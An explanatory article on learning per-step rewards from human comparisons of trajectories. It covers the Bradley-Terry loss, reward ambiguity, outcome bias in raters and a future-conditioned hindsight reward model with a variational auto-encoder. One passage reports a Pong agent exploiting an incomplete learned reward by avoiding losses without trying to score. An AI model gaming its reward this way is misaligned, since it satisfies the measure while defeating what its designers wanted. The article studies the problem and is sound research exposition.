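# Reward models that condition on the future of a trajectory

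## How a per-step reward is learned from judgements of whole trajectories

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. OpenAI's *Spinning Up in Deep RL* describes this as teaching agents to solve tasks by trial and error. The reward is a number given for each step the agent takes. In a board game, the rules determine that number. Nobody knows quite how to write a reward formula for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one.

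A reward model is usually a neural network that takes in one step of behaviour and outputs a reward. It is trained on the judgements of people who watched a whole stretch of recorded behaviour, including how it ended, but the network's input is usually just the one step. Reward models that condition on the future also take in the later part of the recording during training.

### The terms, with one example

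Suppose a robot has to bring a cup of tea from a counter to a table in two steps. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as the cup standing on the counter at the start. In the first step, the robot chooses an *action*, gripping the cup by the handle or by the rim. In the second, it carries the cup to the table. The handle is awkward to grip, so that grip earns a reward of −1, but the tea arrives intact and the carrying step earns 3. The rim grip earns 0, but half the tea spills on the way and the carrying step earns 1. These rewards are *Markovian*, meaning that each depends only on the current state and action. The sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and a fixed-length piece of one is a *segment*.

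A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its discounted rewards. Each reward is discounted by multiplying it by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every earlier step. With γ = 0.9, the handle trajectory has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, and the rim trajectory has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

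The *value function* gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. For a policy that chooses between the two grips with equal probability, the starting state has a value of 1.3. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return when the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy. The *advantage* is the Q-value minus the value of the state, which is 0.4 for the handle and −0.4 for the rim. Training algorithms use quantities like these, which are all computed from per-step rewards, to decide which actions a policy should take more often.

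### Why raters compare segments

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought this method to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They asked people to compare short video clips rather than score every step, mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. On simulated robots, a reward model trained to predict comparisons also did much better than one trained to predict the true total reward of each clip, probably because those totals varied so much in scale. On Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

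The clips lasted one to two seconds, and raters typically took three to five seconds to answer. Single frames would have been only slightly quicker to judge, because raters who saw very little footage spent their time working out what was going on. Matching the results from clips would also have taken many more comparisons. With 700 human comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

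The drawback is that a comparison doesn't record the rater's reason. If a rater prefers the handle clip, we don't know whether the grip or the carrying decided it. Working out how much each step contributed to the result is called *credit assignment*, and here the reward model has to do it.

### The loss

The usual link between comparisons and step rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into the probability that one item beats another. The score of a segment σ with H steps is the sum of its Markovian rewards,

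$$R_\psi(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_\psi(s_t,a_t),$$

where $r_\psi$ is the reward model and ψ stands for its adjustable parameters. The probability that a rater prefers segment A to segment B is then a logistic function of the difference in scores:

$$P_\psi(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[R_\psi(A)-R_\psi(B)\right]\right)}.$$

Write y = 1 when the rater chose A and y = 0 when the rater chose B. Training adjusts ψ to minimise the cross-entropy over all rated pairs:

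$$L(\psi)=-\sum\left[\,y\log P_\psi(A\succ B)+(1-y)\log P_\psi(B\succ A)\,\right].$$

In the tea example, the undiscounted totals are 2 for the handle clip and 1 for the rim clip, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the handle clip with probability 0.73. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the rater does so and 1.31 if the rater chooses the rim clip. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and allowed for a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious. The core method has changed little since then, and *PrefO2O* (2026) starts from the same sum and the same cross-entropy.

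Summing per-step rewards over a segment assumes that raters judge the segment only by what happened inside it, as Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) note in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. A rival model assumes that raters judge how far each action fell short of the best available one.

Summing the rewards also determines how credit is spread across steps. When the rater picks the handle clip, a small increase in the reward for gripping lowers the loss by as much as the same increase in the reward for carrying. Each comparison therefore pushes the rewards for all steps in the preferred segment up equally and those for all steps in the other segment down equally. A difference between the rewards for two steps in the same segment can come only from other comparisons, where those steps or similar ones appear alongside different steps, or from how the network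 happens to generalise.

In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the learned Markovian rewards for a task in which a robot arm closes a box. The rewards were almost flat within each segment and looked little like the true ones. They attribute this to the loss no longer pushing two segments apart once the preferred one has the higher total. In fact, the push only fades: it is 0.5 per step at a tie, 0.27 when the preferred segment's total is higher by 1, and still 0.05 when it is higher by 3. The loss also pushes equally on every step in a segment, which probably accounts for more of the flatness. The practical effect varied by task. With 100 comparisons, policies trained on such rewards closed the box in 1.6% of attempts but succeeded in 98% on a lever-pulling task.

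### From a few ratings to a policy

Christiano and colleagues had raters compare the agent's latest clips and kept updating the reward model while the agent continued to act. When they used only comparisons gathered at the beginning, the reward model captured part of the true reward and the agent exploited the parts left out. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to endless identical volleys.

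Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from recorded data, without collecting new clips, because new attempts by a physical robot can be slow, expensive or dangerous. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) used recorded data for the ratings too. The robot has already performed the recorded segments, so a person can watch replays of two of them and say which is better. They chose the pairs on which several separately trained reward models disagreed most.

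*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting pipeline as two phases with two datasets. The *preference dataset* holds the rated pairs of segments and is small because rating takes human time. The *unlabelled dataset* is much larger and holds trajectories without rewards or ratings, which one or more *behaviour policies* produced earlier.

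1. Fit the reward model to the preference dataset by minimising the loss above.
2. Run the reward model over every state and action in the unlabelled dataset, store the number it gives, and hand the now complete dataset to an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains the policy.

Rewards for single steps are worth learning because an algorithm can use them in the second phase to stitch together good pieces of different recordings. Shin and colleagues showed this with a simulated point robot whose recordings contained only trips between random places in a maze. Given comparisons that favoured counter-clockwise movement, the pipeline produced a policy that circled the maze indefinitely, though no recording contained a full lap.

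They also found that a policy's performance can be a poor measure of the reward model used to train it. On many standard offline benchmarks, replacing all the true rewards with zeros or a constant gave policies about as good as the true rewards did, and sometimes better. A high score on such a task reflects the recordings more than the reward, and this may explain the 98% on lever-pulling.

### What the comparisons leave open

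The first phase checks only differences between segment totals, so it can't distinguish between per-step rewards that give the same totals, even though the second phase uses the reward at each step. Suppose that in the preference dataset the robot always carries the cup after gripping it, and that each rated segment contains both steps. Moving any amount from the reward for carrying a cup by its handle to the reward for gripping the handle then leaves the total at 2 and every prediction unchanged. The table compares the original rewards with a version that moves 13 points from the carrying step to the grip and one that moves 10 points from the grip to the carrying step.

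| | Original | 13 points moved to the grip | 10 points moved to the carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip by the handle | −1 | 12 | −11 |
| Carry by the handle | 3 | −10 | 13 |
| Grip by the rim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry by the rim | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Handle total | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rim total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted chance that a rater prefers the handle | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Handle return at γ = 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
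| Rim return at γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The loss is the same in all three columns, and no number of further ratings of these two clips would distinguish them, but the columns lead to different policies. With the rewards in the last column, an algorithm that maximises the discounted return learns to grip the cup by the rim, the opposite of what the raters wanted. This happens because the loss sums rewards without a discount, while the policy's objective applies one. Gao and colleagues set up the standard pipeline this way.

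The middle column goes wrong for another reason. Suppose the unlabelled dataset includes recordings in which the robot grips the handle and then sets the cup down. No rater compared such a recording, so the reward for setting the cup down is whatever the network happens to produce. If that is near zero, gripping the handle and setting the cup down has a return of about 12, compared with 3.0 for delivering the tea. Two steps that always occurred together in the rated recordings occur separately in the larger dataset, so the arbitrary split of reward between them now determines what the robot does.

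*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward of every reachable step up to *potential shaping*. Potential shaping assigns each state a number Φ, with the same value for all starting states, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step. The middle column is an example, with γ = 1 and Φ = 13 for the state in which the robot holds the cup by its handle. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. If raters compare pieces of every length, including a single step against no step at all, this ambiguity disappears too.

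These results hold only with infinite data and raters whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. They also require the same discount factor in the comparisons and in the policy's objective, a condition not met in the last column. Proper shaping would also have taken 13 points off the reward for setting the cup down, but a finite preference dataset that lacks that step does not enforce this. A few hundred pairs of equal-length segments therefore fall some way short of the theorem's ideal conditions.

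When the two trajectories being compared have equal length, adding the same constant to every step's reward shifts both totals equally and cancels out of the loss. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that this is harmless only if all episodes last equally long. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 makes each step's reward +1, and the best policy is then never to reach the goal. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing episodes of variable length from their tasks.

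How much this matters in practice is harder to say, but Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) measure it fairly directly in *PAWS*. They fitted a scoring function to comparisons of simulated robot-arm segments, using the same summed loss but treating the scores as advantages. They then used the scores to train policies, weighting each action either by its own score or by the total for its segment. With 500 comparisons, the average success rate over ten tasks was 78% with segment totals and 63% to 67% with single-step scores, depending on the network. The gap is not surprising, because 500 pairs of 64-step segments contain 64,000 steps, while the raters' choices provide at most 500 bits of information.

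The set-up favoured weighting by totals because the recordings came from four policies of different skill, so good steps tended to occur near other good steps. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better where quality varies from one action to the next. Weighting by totals also doesn't assign credit to individual steps, so a blunder in a good segment gets the same weight as the steps around it.

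The rater who chose the handle clip had seen the tea arrive, but an ordinary reward model has to score the grip without that information. When a gamble happened to pay off, the model would also give the bet some of the credit for the lucky outcome. A reward model that conditions on the future can also use what came after a step to score it.

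## Making the later part of the trajectory an input to the reward

The *hindsight preference model* of Gao and colleagues makes one change to the standard reward model. To score a step, the network takes in the next k steps of the recording as well as the current state and action. The score of a segment σ with H steps becomes

$$R_\psi(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_\psi\left(s_t,a_t\mid\sigma_{t:\min(t+k,\,H)}\right),$$

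where $\sigma_{i:j}$ is the piece of the segment from step i to step j and the vertical bar means "given". A reward of this kind is a *future-conditioned reward*. The rest of the training stays the same.

Near the end of a segment, fewer than k steps remain, so the window shrinks until it holds only the last step. The model therefore never uses events the rater didn't see. When k is zero, every window holds only the current step, and the model reduces to the Markovian one. In the tea example, one extra step is enough for the model to reward gripping the handle differently depending on whether the robot then carries the cup or sets it down.

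Consecutive windows overlap, so a single event can affect the rewards of several steps. Gao and colleagues use k = 5 by default, so a stumble is part of the input to the reward for the step where it happens and the five steps before it. Their human raters watched clips of simulated hopping and walking robots that lasted 100 steps, or three seconds, so each reward depends on only about 0.15 seconds of the future. Gao and colleagues motivate the model by saying that people judge the overall outcome, but a window this short covers a stumble rather than the outcome of a whole clip. Five steps of a robot's states and actions still contain many numbers, so an auto-encoder first compresses them into a short vector.

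Gao and colleagues interpret the conditional reward as how good the action was, given that this particular future followed. The loss doesn't guarantee that meaning, because it still depends only on the totals. Suppose the robot grips the cup well, but someone then bumps its arm and the cup spills. The reward for the grip, given the spill, can be low even though the grip didn't cause the spill. An agent choosing an action also can't use the conditional reward, because it doesn't know which future will follow. Before training a policy, Gao and colleagues therefore average the conditional reward over the futures that could follow the state and action to get the *averaged reward*.

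The extra input doesn't remove the ambiguity in the comparisons either. Every Markovian reward is also a future-conditioned reward that doesn't depend on its window, so the labels are compatible with at least as many reward functions as before. The extra input does change which of these functions training tends to find, as a small gamble illustrates.

### A gamble, worked through

Gao and colleagues borrow a two-step task from earlier work. The agent first chooses between a gamble, $a_1$, and a safe action, $a_2$. The gamble leads to a good state 10% of the time and to a bad state 90% of the time. The safe action always leads to a neutral state with a reward of 0 and is the better choice on average. The agent then takes the same final action, $a_3$, whichever state it reaches.

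The preference dataset contains four comparisons:

| Comparison | Preferred clip | Other clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gamble, good state | Safe action, neutral state |
| 2 | Gamble, good state | Safe action, neutral state |
| 3 | Gamble, good state | Gamble, bad state |
| 4 | Safe action, neutral state | Gamble, bad state |

The paper defines its labels inconsistently. In the text, y = 1 means that the first clip in a pair wins, but in the loss, y = 0 does. The table follows the loss because the labels are supposed to reflect the true rewards, and under the text's convention the bad state would beat both of the others.

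The gamble appears in five of these clips, and three of them end in the good state. Someone who saw only this dataset would think the gamble usually wins.

Gao and colleagues don't calculate the resulting rewards, but the calculation is short if each reward is a separate entry in a table and every entry starts at zero. The two clips in each pair then start with equal rewards, so one gradient step of size 1 adds 0.5 to every reward in the preferred clip and subtracts 0.5 from every reward in the other.

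The Markovian table has a single entry for the gamble, which gains 0.5 from each of comparisons 1 and 2. In comparison 3 the gamble appears in both clips, so the changes cancel. In comparison 4 the entry loses 0.5, ending at +0.5. The safe action loses 0.5 twice and gains 0.5 once, ending at −0.5, so the table now ranks the gamble higher.

The future-conditioned table has one entry for a gamble that leads to the good state and another for a gamble that leads to the bad state. The winning gamble appears in three preferred clips and gets +1.5. The losing gamble appears in two rejected clips and gets −1.0. The safe action has only one possible future and still gets −0.5. Averaging the two entries for the gamble with its true odds gives

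$$0.1\times 1.5+0.9\times(-1.0)=-0.75,$$

so the safe action now ranks higher.

| Reward after one step | Markovian | Future-conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble, given the good state | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Gamble, given the bad state | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Gamble, averaged at 10% and 90% | +0.5 | −0.75 |
| Safe action | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The correction comes from the odds we use in the averaging. If we use the odds in the preference dataset, where the gamble wins three times out of five, we get 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1.0 = +0.5, and the gamble again looks like the better choice. Conditioning on the future keeps the credit for winning separate from the blame for losing, so we can replace the misleading odds with better ones, which Gao and colleagues get from the unlabelled dataset.

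The Markovian model would also have done better with more representative comparisons. If raters had compared the safe action with gambles that won only 10% of the time, the first gradient step would have lowered the gamble's reward by an average of 0.4 per comparison. The example therefore depends on a mismatch between the rated clips and the environment. Gao and colleagues consider such mismatches common because policies improve after the ratings are collected and researchers often don't choose pairs uniformly.

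A single gradient step also makes the Markovian model look worse than it ends up. After that step, its table still gets comparison 4 wrong, giving the losing gamble a total of −0.5 and the safe clip −1.0. Further training has to fix this, partly by lowering the reward for the gamble. A second step of the same size makes the rewards for the two actions almost equal, and with many more steps the gap settles at about 0.2 in favour of the gamble. In the future-conditioned table, the safe action's lead grows from 0.25 after one step to 0.73 after two, and keeps growing with more steps.

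### The same gamble with neural networks

Gao and colleagues ran the example with neural networks, using 500 random seeds for each model. The preference dataset consisted of the four comparisons. The unlabelled dataset came from an agent that chose between the two actions at random, so the gamble paid off at its true rate. Every run of both models predicted all four labels correctly. The hindsight model consistently gave the safe action the higher reward, while the Markovian model gave the gamble the higher reward in almost half of its runs.

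They had expected the Markovian model to favour the gamble because most of the rated gambles won. But "almost half" is roughly what chance would produce. A better explanation is that the four labels barely constrain the first action's reward. A Markovian model can fit all of them by giving both actions zero and putting all the credit on the final step. The lasting tilt in the table is only about 0.2, which a network's random starting weights could easily outweigh. This is still a problem, and it is hard to notice because the runs with the wrong ranking also had perfect label accuracy.

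Training can still produce the right policy when the reward for the first step is wrong, because an algorithm that maximises the return also counts the reward for the final step. Once a Markovian table fits all four labels, the bad state usually has a low reward, and the gamble leads there nine times out of ten. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that policy training could still find the safe action. They claim that a sensible reward at the first step makes this easier, but the 500 runs compare only rewards and don't test that claim.

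### Whether people judge actions by their outcomes

The labels in the gambling example come from the true rewards, so an unbiased rater would have given the same ones. The example therefore shows how a loss based on totals can misplace credit even without human bias. Gao and colleagues also claim that human raters judge a sequence of actions by its overall outcome rather than by the immediate rewards.

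Psychologists have studied a closely related tendency called *outcome bias*, which is rating a decision higher because it turned out well, even when the outcome reveals nothing new about what the decision-maker knew. If we don't know how carefully a surgeon weighed the risks, a patient's death is some evidence that the surgeon was careless, but it is no further evidence of carelessness once we know the exact risks and everything the surgeon knew.

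Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments designed to meet this condition. In the one closest to the gambling task, 40 students rated the quality of the thinking behind other people's choices between monetary gambles, on a scale from −30 to 30. The students knew all the odds. They were told to assume that a fair roulette wheel had settled every outcome and that the person choosing had known nothing more than the students did.

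In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and he chose the gamble. Students rated his decision 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in whether the gamble paid off, the better outcome raised the rating by an average of 9.91. Students rated the decision higher after the better outcome in 60% of pairs, lower in 12% and the same in 28%.

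The students were also influenced by outcomes that never happened. When the man took the $200, they rated his decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and at 9.3 if it would have won. A future-conditioned reward can't represent this effect, because its input contains only what followed the action the agent took. But a rater who watches two clips with the same starting point can see how the alternative turned out.

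These students saw the same decision with both outcomes, which could have suggested that the outcome was supposed to matter. Baron and Hershey therefore gave each of 111 other students only one version of a card game. Another student picked one of two decks, and a red card won $20 for both of them. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. After two rounds, each participant said whether they would let that student choose for them again.

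When the student had started with the unknown deck and won twice, 13 participants became more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing. When the student had lost twice, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing. In both versions the student switched decks after the first round. Switching was the better decision after a loss, since a black card suggests that the unknown deck contains fewer red ones, but the participants' judgements tracked the student's winnings instead.

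The original experiments were small. The first had only 20 participants and used medical decisions, including a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case in a preregistered study of 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one outcome. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average when the patient survived and 0.68 when he died. The effect was 1.10 standard deviations when a physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had.

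The two studies differ on whether people consider this a mistake. Baron and Hershey asked eight participants in their first experiment whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. In the replication, only 44 of 705 people said that outcomes probably or definitely shouldn't count. Those 44 still gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Many people may therefore defend judging a decision by its outcome, and asking raters to ignore outcomes might not stop them from doing it.

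All this makes it plausible that luck affects the labels used to train reward models. But in the replication, even the decision that ended in death got a positive average rating, so the outcome shifted people's judgement without fully determining it. Both studies also used written descriptions with known odds, and the replication covered a single medical case, with no group that judged the decision without knowing the outcome. Choosing between clips of a robot is a different task, because raters usually say which clip is better, not which decision was wiser, and a good outcome is a sensible reason to prefer a clip.

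Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or its outcome, and that training or the rating interface can influence which they judge. They describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The clip with the scrape has the lower total reward, but they expect most people to prefer it. A hindsight window stops at the end of the clip, so it can't include the crash. The model would have to learn that being close to a wall at high speed is itself bad.

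Gao and colleagues asked their human raters to use some of the same foresight. For the walking robot, raters were told to mark down clips in which it was about to fall, even if it had travelled further. For four of the eight benchmark tasks, a script, not human raters, labelled the pairs by the total true reward of each segment. The Markovian assumption is correct for those labels, and a script has no outcome bias, so any advantage of the hindsight model on those tasks has to come from better credit assignment or some other part of the method.

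### What error-free comparisons leave out

The gambling example gives the right answer partly because of the stakes. Suppose the good state is worth +1 and the bad state −1. The gamble is worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8 on average, so the safe action is the right choice. If the good state is worth +20 instead, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = +1.1 on average, and the agent should take it.

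A rater who always prefers the clip with the higher total gives the same four labels in both cases, because the good state still ranks above the neutral one and the neutral one above the bad one. Training is therefore identical, and the averaged reward is −0.75 for the gamble and −0.5 for the safe action, whatever the prize is worth. Choosing between a gamble and a safe action depends on how far apart the outcomes are, and error-free comparisons record only their order.

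Here, the number of comparisons and the amount of training determine the sizes of the learned rewards. After one gradient step, the averaged reward is higher for the gamble than for the safe action whenever the chance of winning is above 20%. With more training, the rewards for winning and losing become closer to equally far above and below the reward for the safe action, and the threshold rises towards 50%. A 50% threshold happens to be correct for prizes of +1 and −1, but with a prize of +20, the gamble is worth taking when its chance of winning is above about 5%.

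Knox and colleagues prove that, when raters make no errors, comparisons based on total reward may not be enough to recover a reward function with the right optimal policies. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related result for language models, that no training method that learns only which of two answers is better can always pick the most preferred model available, however many comparisons it gets. One model may answer some questions better than its rival and others worse, and the comparisons don't measure how much each difference matters. The gamble involves the same kind of trade-off, but between wins and losses instead of questions.

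Raters' errors can supply some of the missing information. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people make more mistakes when two clips are close in value, so the error rate indicates the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues rely on this in their result that unlimited comparisons determine rewards up to potential shaping. In practice, inferring the difference from errors works only when the difference is small. If two clips differ by 1, the formula predicts that raters choose the worse one 27% of the time. If they differ by 9, which is where the gamble above breaks even, raters choose the worse one about once in 8,100 comparisons. Distinguishing a prize slightly above 9 from one slightly below it would take an enormous number of ratings.

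Raters who judged the quality of decisions would avoid the problem. Whether or not the gamble had won, they would prefer the safe clip when the prize was +1 and the gamble when it was +20, so their labels would differ between the two cases. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind are enough to recover a reward function with the right optimal policies. But the raters would need to know the odds and the best available action, and research on outcome bias suggests that the result would sway many of them even then.

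Longer clips can also reveal the stakes, provided that raters add up the outcomes they see. Suppose they compare ten safe choices with ten gambles, of which one wins and nine lose. The gambles total −8 when the prize is +1 and +11 when it is +20, so even an error-free rater would label the two cases differently.

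## Modelling futures that were not observed and averaging over them

Averaging the reward for the gamble was easy because it had only two outcomes with known odds. For a robot hand turning a pen, nobody can list the possible futures, let alone give their probabilities, and a recording shows only the future that happened.

We could label each step in the unlabelled dataset using the one future that actually followed it. A recorded gamble that paid off would then get a reward of +1.5, and one that didn't would get −1.0, although the agent made the same choice in the same state. An algorithm that estimates expected returns could average out these differences if the same step appeared many times. But a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the result would depend on how well a network generalises between similar states.

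Gao and colleagues instead use the averaged reward, which covers every future σ that could follow:

$$\bar r_\psi(s,a)=\int p(\sigma\mid s,a)\,r_\psi(s,a\mid\sigma)\,d\sigma.$$

Here $p(\sigma\mid s,a)$ is the probability density of the future σ when the behaviour policy keeps acting after this step. Both recorded gambles now get −0.75.

### Compressing a future into a code

This integral is hard to compute even for a short window. The simulated hand in the pen task has 24 degrees of freedom, so five future hand poses alone take 120 numbers. Dividing each number into just two ranges would give about 10³⁶ combinations to sum over. Drawing random futures and averaging their rewards avoids that sum, but we need a way to draw several futures for a state that appears only once in the recordings. The reward network would also have to learn from a few hundred comparisons which of the raw numbers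 matter.

Gao and colleagues address both problems with a *conditional variational auto-encoder*. An auto-encoder compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. A variational auto-encoder uses a probability distribution over codes, so it can also generate new examples from randomly drawn codes. "Conditional" means that each of the model's three parts also receives the current state and action. They train the three parts together on the unlabelled dataset, since training requires no ratings.

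The *encoder* turns a recorded future into a latent code z, a short vector that represents that future. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and each state-action pair is one input token. A transformer computes its output at each position by combining information from the positions its mask allows. The encoder's mask is *anti-causal*, so each position can use only itself and later positions, whereas the causal mask in language models allows only the position itself and earlier ones. The code for step t therefore summarises what follows step t. To produce the code, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, $q_\theta(z\mid s,a,\sigma)$, and z is drawn at random from it.

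The *decoder* takes the current state and action, the code, and an offset between 0 and k, and reconstructs the state and action that many steps later. At offset 0, it only has to copy the current state and action. Since the decoder handles each offset separately, it can produce the whole window at once, and an error at one step doesn't carry over into the next. The drawback is that any information linking the steps has to be in the code or in the current state and action.

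The *prior* is a small network that predicts a distribution over codes, $f_\theta(z\mid s,a)$, from the current state and action alone. In the tea example, one code might stand for carrying the cup after gripping its handle and another for setting it down. The prior gives the probability of each code without using the rest of the recording, which the encoder uses to pick the code that matches what the robot did next.

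### The evidence lower bound

To generate a future with this model, we draw a code from the prior and run the decoder. The probability of a particular future is therefore a sum over codes:

$$\log p(\sigma\mid s,a)=\log\sum_z f_\theta(z\mid s,a)\,p_\theta(\sigma\mid s,a,z).$$

Training should make this value high for the recorded futures, but there may be far too many codes to sum over, and most have nothing to do with the future in question. Multiplying and dividing each term by the encoder's probability turns the sum into an average over codes drawn from the encoder:

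$$\log p(\sigma\mid s,a)=\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\theta}\left[\frac{f_\theta(z\mid s,a)\,p_\theta(\sigma\mid s,a,z)}{q_\theta(z\mid s,a,\sigma)}\right].$$

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives a lower bound:

$$\log p(\sigma\mid s,a)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(\sigma\mid s,a,z)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left[q_\theta(z\mid s,a,\sigma)\,\|\,f_\theta(z\mid s,a)\right].$$

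Training maximises the right-hand side, which is called the *evidence lower bound*. The expectation is the reconstruction term, which is high when the decoder can rebuild the recorded future from the code. The KL divergence is the average of log(q/f) over codes drawn from the encoder. It is zero when the prior matches the encoder exactly and grows as the encoder's codes become harder to predict from the state and action.

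The gamble shows how these terms trade off. Suppose the decoder outputs a probability for each outcome. If the code identifies the outcome, the decoder can assign it probability 1, but the prior can't predict the code any better than the odds allow. If the code contains no information, the prior predicts it perfectly, but the decoder has to use the odds. The table gives averages over many gambles, using natural logarithms.

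| | Code identifies the outcome | Code contains no information |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction term | 0 | −0.325 |
| KL divergence | 0.325 | 0 |
| Objective with a KL weight of 1 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| Objective with a KL weight of 0.1 | −0.033 | −0.325 |

Under the standard bound, an informative code and an uninformative one score the same, because the decoder can represent the odds without the code. Gao and colleagues multiply the KL divergence by 0.1, which makes the informative code score clearly better. The objective is then no longer a true lower bound on the log-probability, but they need useful codes more than a valid bound.

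Lowering the weight doesn't change which prior fits a given encoder best, because the prior appears only in the KL term. The best prior is the encoder's distribution averaged over the futures that follow the state and action:

$$f^*(z\mid s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\left[q_\theta(z\mid s,a,\sigma)\right].$$

For the gamble, the ideal prior assigns 10% probability to the winning code and 90% to the losing code. Averaging the reward over codes drawn from this prior gives the same result as drawing real futures, encoding each one and averaging the rewards. The method relies on this equality, which holds only to the extent that the trained prior is close to the ideal one.

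### One step through the pipeline

Suppose that in one step of a rated clip, the robot grips the cup by its handle. While fitting the reward model, Gao and colleagues pass that step and the next five through the encoder and sample a code. The code therefore describes what the rater saw after the grip. The reward network takes the state, the action and the code as input, and is trained with the usual loss.

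Now suppose the unlabelled dataset contains a similar grip. To label it, they leave the recorded future aside and draw N codes from the prior. The label is the average reward:

$$\bar r_\psi(s_t,a_t)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_\psi\left(s_t,a_t,z^{(i)}\right),\qquad z^{(i)}\sim f_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

By default, N is 20 and the code is a 128-dimensional categorical variable. The auto-encoder trains for 250,000 updates and the reward network for 100,000.

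With 20 samples, the standard error of each label is about 22% (1/√20) of the standard deviation of the conditional reward across futures. After one gradient step in the gambling example, the two possible rewards are +1.5 and −1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The gamble's label therefore has a standard error of 0.17 around its average of −0.75. About 12% of the gamble's labels would include no wins and equal −1.0. About 4% would include five or more wins and exceed the safe action's reward of −0.5. The errors average out to zero, so they tend to cancel when an algorithm learns from many similar steps. A rare but very important outcome would need more samples.

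Sampling might not be necessary. Gao and colleagues don't specify whether the 128 dimensions form one choice among 128 options or several smaller groups. With a single choice, running the reward network once for each option and weighting the results by their prior probabilities would give the exact average, using about six times as much computation as 20 samples. But a single choice can carry at most 7 bits of information about the next five steps. With 16 groups of eight options, the code could carry 48 bits, and sampling would be the only practical way to average over its roughly 280 trillion combinations.

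### Where the latent model can fail

The code may end up with no effect on the decoder's output. *Improving Unsupervised Hierarchical Representation with Reinforcement Learning* (An, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this *posterior collapse* and describes it as a persistent problem in auto-encoders with several layers of codes. It corresponds to the column in the table above where the code contains no information. The consequences for preference learning are fairly mild, because a reward model that receives meaningless codes can still use the state and action. It becomes a Markovian reward model with some added noise.

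Gao and colleagues show a recorded segment next to a very accurate reconstruction as evidence that the code is informative. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the decoder also receives the current state and action. Five steps is a short time for a simulated robot, and its current motion may largely determine where it will be. A better test would be to give the decoder codes from other recordings. If the reconstructions stayed just as accurate, the code would be contributing nothing.

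A prior that doesn't match the encoder does more damage, because the averaging uses the prior's probabilities. Gao and colleagues checked the prior at one state and action from the dataset by simulating many continuations with a policy trained to imitate the recordings. Continuations more likely under that policy tended to have codes more likely under the prior. This shows that the prior ranks futures roughly correctly there, but averaging needs accurate probabilities. If the prior gave winning the gamble a 25% chance instead of 10%, it would still rank losing as more likely, but the averaged reward would be 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 1.0 = −0.375, and the gamble would again rank above the safe action.

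A prior that fits poorly also tends to spread its probability too widely. The KL divergence heavily penalises a prior for giving almost no probability to a code the encoder uses, but penalises it much less for giving probability to codes the encoder never uses for that state and action. When that happens, some of the 20 samples will represent futures that are very unlikely or even impossible.

Longer windows make all of this harder because they allow more possible futures, while the code stays the same size and the number of samples stays at 20. Gao and colleagues found that policies got worse once k became too large, and suspect that the auto-encoder could no longer represent the segments accurately.

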